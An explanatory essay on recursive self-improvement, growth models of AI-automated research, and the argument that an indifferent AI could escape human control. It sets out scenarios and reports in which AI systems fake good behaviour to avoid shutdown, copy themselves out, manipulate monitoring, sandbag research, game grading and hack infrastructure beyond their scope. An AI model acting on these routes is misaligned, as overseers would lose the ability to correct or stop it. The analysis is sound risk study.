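# Recursive self-improvement and the argument that an AI indifferent to humans could outpace the human response

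## The argument and its assumptions

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that this process could lead to an AI far more capable than its makers. If that AI gave no weight to human welfare, they say, it could escape human control before any government understood what was happening. The argument has persuaded some of the best-known researchers in the field that their own work endangers human survival, while others of similar standing think it is nonsense.

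### Basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that nobody chose by hand. Developers run data through a large network of simple calculations, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the output improves. Developers first train a chatbot to predict the next word of a text. Later training pushes it towards answers that human raters like and solutions that pass a check, such as the right answer to a maths problem. The finished weights fit in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model.

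In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, describes AI models as "grown rather than crafted". Engineers understand the procedure that shapes the numbers inside a model, but they understand much less of what those numbers do. When a model flatters its users or makes things up, engineers can't fix it by deleting a line of code, because no such line is responsible.

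Training a model and running it both take compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them. Data centres house thousands of these chips and supply the power and cooling they need. An agent is a model set up to take actions over many steps, not only to answer questions. For example, it may write code, run it, read the error message, try again, and send the result to a colleague. A company can run many copies of one model as agents at the same time. A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less.

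### Six premises

Writers put the argument in different ways and often leave parts of it unsaid. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book that Soares wrote with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, counts three premises that the book defends at length and two more, equally important, that it leaves implicit. The reviewer concludes that the book proves a fair bit less than it states. Spelled out, the argument about speed and control has six premises:

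1. The AI is indifferent to people. Its goals give no weight to human welfare, for or against.
2. Its abilities grow fast, until they exceed those of the people who would have to stop it.
3. It can copy itself onto other hardware, so that switching off one machine does not end it.
4. It thinks and acts faster than people do.
5. People do not notice its early steps, or they notice and misunderstand them.
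6. By the time people act, no remedy open to them works.

If all six assumptions hold, the AI reaches a position from which no one can remove it, and what happens to people afterwards depends on its goals, which take no account of them.

Six independent premises that are each 80 per cent likely have only about a 26 per cent chance of all being true. Yudkowsky warned of a related problem in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*: each added detail makes a story less probable but tends to make it more convincing to readers. Multiplying the premises' probabilities is too pessimistic about the argument, though, because the premises are not independent. If an AI were much more capable than people, that capability would make it better at both copying itself and hiding. The conclusion can also sometimes hold when one premise fails. An AI may still win even if it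 grows slowly, provided it conceals itself well, or even if it never copies itself, provided it acts quickly enough.

### From Good to Bostrom

In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, later proposed a mechanism for this, first in 1959 and then in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

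The philosopher Toby Ord identifies a gap in Good's argument. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord reads Good as assuming that the step repeats, with each machine designing the next. Good's definition gives the first step but does not settle whether later steps stay large or come more quickly, which is a question for growth models.

Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, a claim reproduced in organism.earth's collection of his sayings, so he was not raising an alarm either. He acknowledged the danger in a condition that many quotations omit. In the longer extract on Bookmate, the machine is the last invention people need ever make "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

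Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter made that condition the main problem and compared the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium. Whether such a reaction sustains itself depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. Below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi ran the pile at 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. The reaction was controllable only because a small share of the neutrons, fewer than one in a hundred, emerge some ten seconds late and slow the average cycle. Without them, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same value of *k*. In Yudkowsky's parallel, an AI's self-improvement dies out if each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements and runs away if it leads to 1.0006,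 although nobody watching the work would see much difference between the two.

The story of Fermi's pile shows that a smooth build-up can hide a threshold, and that the delay in the feedback loop determines whether anyone can keep up. However, it cannot show that AI research has such a threshold. Fermi had calculated in advance, to within a layer of bricks, where the pile would go critical, but no one in 2008 could make a comparable calculation for AI. That year, the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky online about how fast an AI could improve itself, and they later published the debate as a book.

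Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, arranged these ideas into a takeover scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary, the scenario begins when researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI takes over most of that work, and an intelligence explosion makes it strongly superintelligent. In the covert preparation phase, it forms a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice so that its programmers do not shut it down, and escapes their control if it has to. It acts openly only once it is so capable that it has nothing left to gain from hiding.

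Bostrom counts an AI's abilities in areas such as strategy and economic productivity as "superpowers" only if they substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. His scenario also assumes that the AI has no intellectual peers and that humans have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. It therefore does not cover a world with several AIs of similar strength, some of them working for the defenders.

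The self-improvement phase now looks rather different from the one Yudkowsky and Bostrom described, which was mainly a single program rewriting itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's research department, where AI systems take on a growing share of the research, the research yields better systems, and these enlarge and speed up the workforce. Chan, Winter and their co-authors, who include the Turing Award winners Andrew Barto, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, expect AI to automate most of this work within a few years. The process doesn't require secrecy, because it runs on the company's own compute with the company's approval.

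That change affects the indifference premise. If each generation is a new system, an indifferent AI's goals do not automatically pass to its successor, and the developers get another chance to train in better goals. But Chan and colleagues and Ord both point out that an AI with the wrong goals could corrupt later systems once it does the research.

Self-improvement is only one way to satisfy premise 2. Yudkowsky's chapter lists others, such as a promising prototype that attracts enough money to run on a thousand times more hardware. An AI that its developers had already trained to be good enough at hacking, persuasion and planning could do without self-improvement. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, find that a different kind of catastrophe dominates at each level of AI ability, so an AI could be dangerous below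 the highest level. Proof that recursive self-improvement stalls would therefore weaken the argument considerably but not refute it.

### Why indifference is enough

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) worry that an AI may have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive. The argument does not require the AI to hate anyone, and they dismiss as science fiction the robot rebellion in which machines come to resent their low status.

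This rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different final goals have reason to take many of the same intermediate steps. Suppose one AI's sole goal is to make paperclips (the stock example in this literature) and another's is to prove theorems. Both do better with more energy, materials and computers, and both do better if nobody switches them off, since an AI that is off can't pursue its goal. So each has a reason to gather resources, which people own, and to guard against interference from people, who can switch it off, although neither goal mentions people. The same reasoning applies to concealment. Yudkowsky and colleagues observe that an AI that expects its makers to destroy it if it shows its goals has a reason to imitate a benevolent one until it is strong.

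Soares uses human appetites to explain how an AI trained to be helpful could end up indifferent to humans. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which kept them well fed in the environment where it evolved but led them to invent junk food once they had the technology. Similarly, a drive that only overlaps with helpfulness scores the same in training as real helpfulness, and the difference may show only when the AI has more options. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, objected that newer models behave much better than older ones. Soares replied that real concern and accidental overlap would both produce good behaviour in training, so we can't use that behaviour to tell which one a model has. Soares put more weight on odd cases, such as chatbots that feed a user's delusions even though the same models, if asked, say one should tell such a person to get some sleep.

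This takes away some of the reassurance, but it does not show that an AI would be indifferent to people. The odd cases are evidence of drives that nobody intended, and a model could have such drives and still have real concern for its users. The argument does support the weaker claim that intelligence does not by itself produce concern for people. The economist Bryan Caplan, a critic of Yudkowsky's position, agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice" (Caplan 2016).

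An AI that is indifferent to humans might still leave them alone, because exterminating them might take a lot of effort. In a comment on *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 forum post about how a takeover might go, a reader argues that an AI that already runs everything has no overwhelming motive to kill humans, because individuals could no longer seriously resist it. According to another comment, people are also useful as workers until robots can replace them.

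In the exchange Caplan was replying to, Yudkowsky answers that an AI gives something up by leaving people alive, because they occupy land, consume energy and consist of atoms that could be made into paperclips. Harm can also be a side effect. According to the forum post, humans have killed 80 per cent of chimpanzees in about a century, largely through habitat loss, poaching and disease, even though human laws forbid killing them. People who remain free and competent can also build another AI with different goals, which is why the leading AI in the 2008 chapter's scenario halts or slows rival projects.

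The strength of the reply depends on the AI's goal. If more resources always serve that goal, the AI has a reason to take everything. But an AI with a modest goal, such as finishing one task by Friday, has hardly any reason to seize a power station, and the classic texts tend to treat a problem with maximisers as a problem with AI in general. Yudkowsky himself cautions in his chapter that an AI able to improve itself need not choose to. The reply also requires "indifferent" to mean giving people a weight of exactly zero. The Earth is a tiny part of what an AI capable of leaving it could reach, so even a slight regard for people might be enough to spare them. Instrumental convergence therefore makes a better case that an indifferent AI would take control away from people than that it would kill them all, and the argument about outpacing the human response requires only the loss of control.

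### The race as an inequality

Everything after the indifference premise comes down to a comparison of two periods. One is the time the AI needs to reach a position from which people cannot dislodge it. The other is the response time, which is the time people need to detect a rogue AI, attribute the events to it, decide what to do, and carry it out. The argument succeeds if

*T*(AI) < *T*(detect) + *T*(attribute) + *T*(decide) + *T*(execute)

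with both sides measured from the AI's first unsanctioned act, for example copying its weights to a computer outside the company.

In an invented example, the AI needs 30 days to spread so widely that no one can shut it down. People take 20 days to notice that something is wrong, 5 to work out that an AI is behind it, 10 to agree on a plan and 3 to carry it out. That makes 38 days, which is 8 too many. If they had settled beforehand who decides, and the decision took one day, the total would be 29 days and they would stop the same AI with a day to spare.

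The AI's time is counted from its first unsanctioned act, so any growth before then is excluded. A company may deliberately take a system through most of its self-improvement, and the more capable the system is when it first acts without permission, the less time it needs afterwards. An intelligence explosion could take a year and end in an escape that takes a day. People can also prepare before the first unsanctioned act, for example by installing monitoring or rehearsing a shutdown.

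The sum assumes that the four human steps follow one another. In practice some can overlap, as when an operator cuts the power to a data centre first and investigates later, which makes the true response time shorter than the sum. But if a remedy fails, people have to return to an earlier step, and the response takes longer. If they never detect anything, the right-hand side has no limit, and even a very slow AI wins. This is why Bostrom's scenario depends so heavily on covert preparation.

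Whether people "cannot dislodge" an AI depends on what they are willing to do as well as what they are able to do, since a remedy that would wreck the economy may never be used. People who reply that governments could always use nuclear weapons are in effect assuming that almost no position is secure against people who are desperate enough.

### A strong version and a weak one

In the strong version of the argument, the AI needs only hours or days, and people get no warning. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is the standard source. He considers a mind running a million times faster than a brain, for which a year of thought would pass every 31 seconds, and sketches one route from ordering custom DNA by e-mail to self-built molecular machinery in about a week. He claims only that this route is imaginable. He also says that people cannot count on warning far in advance, since people living through past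 technological revolutions mostly did not see them coming. If all this is right, response plans are nearly worthless, and the only protection that counts is an AI that, in Yudkowsky's words, "does not want to hurt you".

Yudkowsky assumed such speed partly out of caution. He called large, sudden jumps in ability the conservative assumption, as an engineer designs a bridge for a heavier load than it will probably carry. He also wrote that such jumps are probable, which needs different support, because planning for the worst case requires only that it be possible.

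In the weak version, the AI takes months or longer, and there are warnings, but they do not lead to action. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes such a case. A company relies on an AI adviser that it does not understand. The adviser provides steady advances while secretly planting copies of itself in competitors' systems. Over a few years, rival powers automate their economies and armies for fear of falling behind. By then, the AI controls what human experts see on the screens they use to monitor events. The post argues that none of this needs exotic technology. A critical commenter replies that the whole story depends on robots, factories and weapons, and that the AI would be stopped if people kept those under human control or if other AIs stood in the way.

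The plainest objection to any slow takeover is that people would simply turn the machines off. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen replies in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that societies could not easily turn off Facebook or X either, even if these did more harm than good, because daily life and powerful interests have grown around them. The comparison is fair for harms that are gradual and open to dispute, but weaker for emergencies, in which governments have closed borders and grounded aircraft at enormous economic cost. So the weak version of the argument depends on warnings that stay ambiguous, or that arrive while the systems are making a great deal of money. Some warnings have already come. Chan and colleagues recount how roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents acted outside their intended scope and hacked into the company Hugging Face.

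The weak version is much easier to believe because it requires less of the AI and assumes only failings that governments have shown before. The outcome it describes is also easier to prevent, because people would have months to change course. Evidence against the strong version, such as the fact that laboratory work cannot run at the speed of thought, does not refute the weak one. Readers should watch for authors who defend the weak version and then draw the conclusions of the strong one.

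### Who accepts the argument

Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano's reason is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. The dissenters include Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain. Nielsen quotes LeCun as calling talk of existential risk "preposterous" and Ng as comparing it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

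The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more developed case against the argument. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they expect AI to transform the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt a new method and rebuild their work around it. They argue that a system may be highly intelligent and still control very little, and that people will not trust it with important tasks if it has misbehaved in small ones. In a follow-up guide later that year, they kept this position and explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. If they are right, an AI gains power about as fast as institutions give it away, and people have years to respond. Their case is weakest where an AI could gain power without being given it, for example by stealing a password or renting chips.

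## How AI research done by AI could accelerate

The companies that build AI are handing work over to it quickly, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to do so slowly. Much of the work these companies hand over is making better AI. If each model helps produce its successor sooner, abilities could grow fast enough to satisfy the argument's second premise, that an AI becomes more capable than the people who would have to stop it.

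When a company adds AI agents to its research workforce, it finds ways to improve AI sooner. Some improvements reduce the computing power each agent needs, so the same chips can run more agents. Others make agents more capable, so they can do tasks that only people could do before. The company then uses the improved model in the next round of research.

Older technologies have also helped improve themselves, as when engineers use fast computers to design faster chips. Chan and colleagues think AI differs because it could take over more of the work. They concentrate on software because a company can use better software almost at once but must wait years for factories to make better chips. Each improvement adds research labour, but the next idea is usually harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or dwindles depends on whether the added labour outweighs the added difficulty.

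### The growth equation

Ord sets out the standard model of this contest, an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is the efficiency of AI, or how much useful work it does per unit of compute, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast efficiency rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is, and ^ means "to the power of".

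The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The other exponent, β (beta), describes how quickly good ideas run out. At β = 0, a team of constant size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, the same team would raise it by the same amount every year, so the percentage gain would shrink.

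So with a human team of fixed size, the percentage gain falls for any β above 0. AI researchers change this, because better AI enlarges the team. Once AI does all the research, labour equals compute (*C*) multiplied by efficiency, or *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Efficiency now grows at a rate proportional to a power of its current level. If λ and β are equal, that power is 1 and efficiency doubles at regular intervals. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer than the last. If λ is larger, each doubling takes less time, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Something outside the equation must intervene by that date.

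Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues use it for the returns to research effort, λ/β. From here on, *r* means λ/β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, for example, the exponent is 1.3 and *r* is 1.6. For any positive β, the two values fall on the same side of 1, because each exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

More intuitively, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Under full automation, doubling efficiency also doubles the research workforce. If *r* is above 1, each round of research therefore produces more than enough labour for the next.

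*A* measures efficiency, so the equation describes a growing number of researchers of the same quality, which is why Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as a lower bound on what could happen, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### Why the length of a cycle matters

The equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas a company designs, trains and tests a model before putting it to work. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite by a given date. Infinitely many cycles would have to fit in before that date, so their lengths must shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum. Cycles of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years, but the sum of cycles of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit, even though these also shrink towards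 zero.

The size of the improvement in each cycle matters surprisingly little, as long as the improvements add up without limit. In one of Ord's comparisons, a system that makes enormous gains in every cycle never reaches infinity because its cycles shrink slightly too slowly, while another that makes tiny, diminishing gains does reach it.

Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and run on those computers. Each doubling of speed then halves the time to the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and the infinite series ends at year four. Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because people have to build and test something.

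| Speed reached | Length of the doubling, no floor | Date reached, no floor | Length of the doubling, three-month floor | Date reached, three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 24 months | month 24 | 24 months | month 24 |
| 4× | 12 months | month 36 | 12 months | month 36 |
| 8× | 6 months | month 42 | 6 months | month 42 |
| 16× | 3 months | month 45 | 3 months | month 45 |
| 32× | 1.5 months | month 46.5 | 3 months | month 48 |
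| 64× | 0.75 months | month 47.25 | 3 months | month 51 |

The floor changes nothing until month 45. At year four, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. After that they double four times a year, a 16-fold gain, so at year five they are 512 times as fast as at the start.

Solomonoff's model favours acceleration by assuming that every doubling needs the same amount of work, but Ord points out that keeping chips improving at their historical rate has taken more and more labour and money. Ord also thinks a minimum generation time is likely. Some improvement loops take decades, such as inventing a successor to today's chip-printing machines, while finding better ways to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but the gains would probably soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

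On this view, growth in an intelligence explosion would most likely speed up while automation shortens the cycles, settle into a fast but steady exponential once they can't get any shorter, and level off when AI approaches some limit of hardware, data or method. This pattern rules out a mathematical singularity but leaves most of the danger in place. Ord notes that research running ten times faster, with no further acceleration, would deliver a decade of progress every year.

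### Estimates of the returns to research effort

No fully automated AI laboratory exists in which to measure *r*, so researchers estimate it from how much human effort past gains in efficiency required. Chan and colleagues rely on an analysis of this kind by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stays in that range after full automation and nothing else slows research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

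Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. The first takes 4.5 months, roughly the current doubling time for training efficiency. Nine doublings take 17 months, and by then the growth rate is more than ten times what it was, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

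The λ value of 1.40 looks odd. In Ord's version of the equation, λ cannot exceed 1, since doubling the number of researchers should at best double the output. The higher value suggests that some of the progress attributed to researchers came from something else, possibly compute, which Chan and colleagues note grew rapidly over the same years. Scaling both inputs down until λ is 1, with *r* unchanged, lengthens the timescale from 17 months to about 23, a fairly small change.

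There would be no acceleration if *r* were below 1, and the estimates are uncertain enough to allow that. The 90 per cent intervals for two of the three subfields extend down to 0.73 and 0.38. The estimates would be lower if the effect of growing compute were removed, and higher if they included other improvements, such as better training after the initial phase and better use of tools.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a more cautious conclusion using a model that separates making AI cheaper from making it more capable. In the standard equation, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI must both become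 cheaper to run and take over more kinds of task, and each of these processes has its own version of *r* that must exceed 1.

The central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, just above the threshold, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability it is 3.45. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are rough and describe the past. Knowing exactly how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

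### What could slow the loop

**Compute for experiments.** Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company had a million new AI researchers and no extra chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If it can, the standard equation's condition for an explosion applies. If it can't, compute limits research, and growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu think it implausible that ideas get easier to find, since human researchers alone would then have been enough to set off an explosion.

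Whitfill and Wu tested whether researchers can substitute for compute by checking how the mix of staff and compute at four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed between 2014 and 2024, as wages rose and computing got cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if one input can readily replace the other and 0 if it can't replace it at all. Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that labour substitutes easily for compute. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead counted experiments near the size of the largest current models, which have become more expensive as those models have grown. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and an elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

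The two results can't both be right, and the data are too limited to choose between them. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio that comes from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The main question is whether small experiments predict what will work in a very large model. More efficient software does not by itself remove the compute bottleneck, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and large models in the same proportion. But the bottleneck would ease if AI researchers learned to predict better from small experiments.

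**Data.** Chan and colleagues argue that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers have partly worked around this by having models attempt maths and coding problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method suits AI research well, since an agent can change a piece of training code, run it and measure the result. It suits biology less, because feedback from experiments is slower and costs more.

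Ord observes that even unlimited compute might not produce skill at tasks whose results no program can score. An intelligence explosion could therefore be lopsided. Among the skills relevant to an AI's escape, breaking into a server is easy to score, but predicting how a government will react to a crisis is much harder to practise.

**Tasks that resist automation.** Suppose AI takes over nine-tenths of the work in a research project and does it instantly, while people take as long as before to do the remaining tenth. The project then takes a tenth as long, and a faster AI could not shorten it further. For acceleration to continue, AI has to keep taking over more of the remaining work.

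Tadepalli estimates how fast this happens from the "time horizon" tracked by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. Tasks that are hard to automate were therefore the sole obstacle in only 7 per cent of the simulated draws, compared with 37 per cent for slow gains in efficiency. But this method judges a task's difficulty only by its length. An AI could be bad at choosing which research problem to spend the next six months on, even though a skilled person may need only an afternoon to decide.

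Training a leading model can take three months or more. An AI that could design its successor in an afternoon would still have to wait for the training run to finish. Developers can shorten the wait by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding methods that need less training for the same result. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either approach can shorten it. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which would at least let outsiders see whether those times are getting shorter.

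### How much of the research AI does now

Companies can measure activity most easily. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August. To get the second figure, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. It published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

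The amount of code written is a poor measure of research output. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate that this would raise a researcher's total output more than twofold, but far less than eightfold, if the code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues dispute even that estimate. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their own work, the median respondent reported being three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated their gains from AI.

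OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Its agents worked fewer total hours than its human researchers until June 2026, but by mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every one done by humans. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these counts.

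The best evidence on progress itself comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many tests rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

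Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of it, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

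Under Anthropic's safety policy, a roughly doubled pace counts as dramatic acceleration. The company wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

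The result also bears on a dispute about how much faster researchers must work before progress doubles. Anthropic had estimated that it would take a roughly fortyfold gain in productivity, about ten times the gain it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about fivefold. METR's finding fits the lower number much better, since none of the surveys or code counts shows a gain close to fortyfold.

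Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes a similar extrapolation and lists several ways it might fail. One doubling can't show whether the acceleration compounds, because progress can speed up once and then hold its new pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that an earlier version of such an index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can produce a speedup like that without any feedback loop. Ord argues more generally that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on returns beyond that period.

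### The sceptics' case

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained acceleration is a strong claim and that its defenders have not given strong enough evidence for it. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up an entire process, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. The growth models already include the first two points, as β and as the frictions, but the data on both are still too poor to settle the question. The third point depends on how performance is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players, but Elo is a logarithmic scale. As Ord points out, the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a given opponent.

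El Louadi made a more empirical case in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), writing that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper. Experiments produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then stalled. Progress followed a smooth curve with no sign of acceleration, and companies sustained it by using more and more compute. Annual spending on research had risen from 52 billion dollars to 250 billion, while annual gains on a well-known exam for AI models had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6.

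A year later, part of this is out of date. METR has measured an acceleration at Anthropic that growth in compute does not explain, and attributes most of it to AI. The shrinking exam gains were weak evidence even in 2025, because scores on a test with a maximum of 100 must level off as they approach it. It is still true that no AI has improved itself for long without people. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up.

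A newer objection is that an AI agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this finding from a review of hundreds of studies of self-improving agents. A system may produce a series of stronger agents while the procedure that makes them stays as its designers wrote it. Mistaken feedback can also accumulate over successive rounds and make later versions worse. Recursive self-improvement requires the research itself to improve, and few current measurements test that directly.

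### What the loop means for an escape

Because the loop runs on the company's own hardware and each cycle takes weeks or months, staff can see the models getting better, and outsiders can too if the company lets them in. The company can also interrupt the loop. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and suspended one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. But interrupting the loop is easier than keeping it stopped. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models further in August, the computing capacity it gave them fell by 59 per cent within a week, but its teams moved most of that capacity to work on other models.

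An AI that escaped would also lose research speed, which in the growth equation depends on compute raised to the power λ. With a hundredth of the company's compute and the same efficiency, it would do research at a tenth of the company's pace if λ is 0.5, and at a hundredth if λ is 1. The company could meanwhile build a stronger AI. An AI that wants to become much more capable therefore has a reason to stay, behave well and let its developers pay for the research, which is Bostrom's covert preparation in a more ordinary setting. If it does, its capabilities would grow in plain view for months, and people could use that time to prepare. They could not tell from rising test scores, however, whether the AI has harmful goals.

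Such an AI also risks creating a successor that doesn't share its goals. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to get safely to full, aligned self-improvement, and the AI may not know either. If it wants paperclips and helps to train a more powerful system that wants something else, it will probably end up with fewer paperclips than if it had done nothing. To avoid this, it might do poor research on purpose, or try to plant its own goals in the next model, a danger that Chan and colleagues and Ord both raise.

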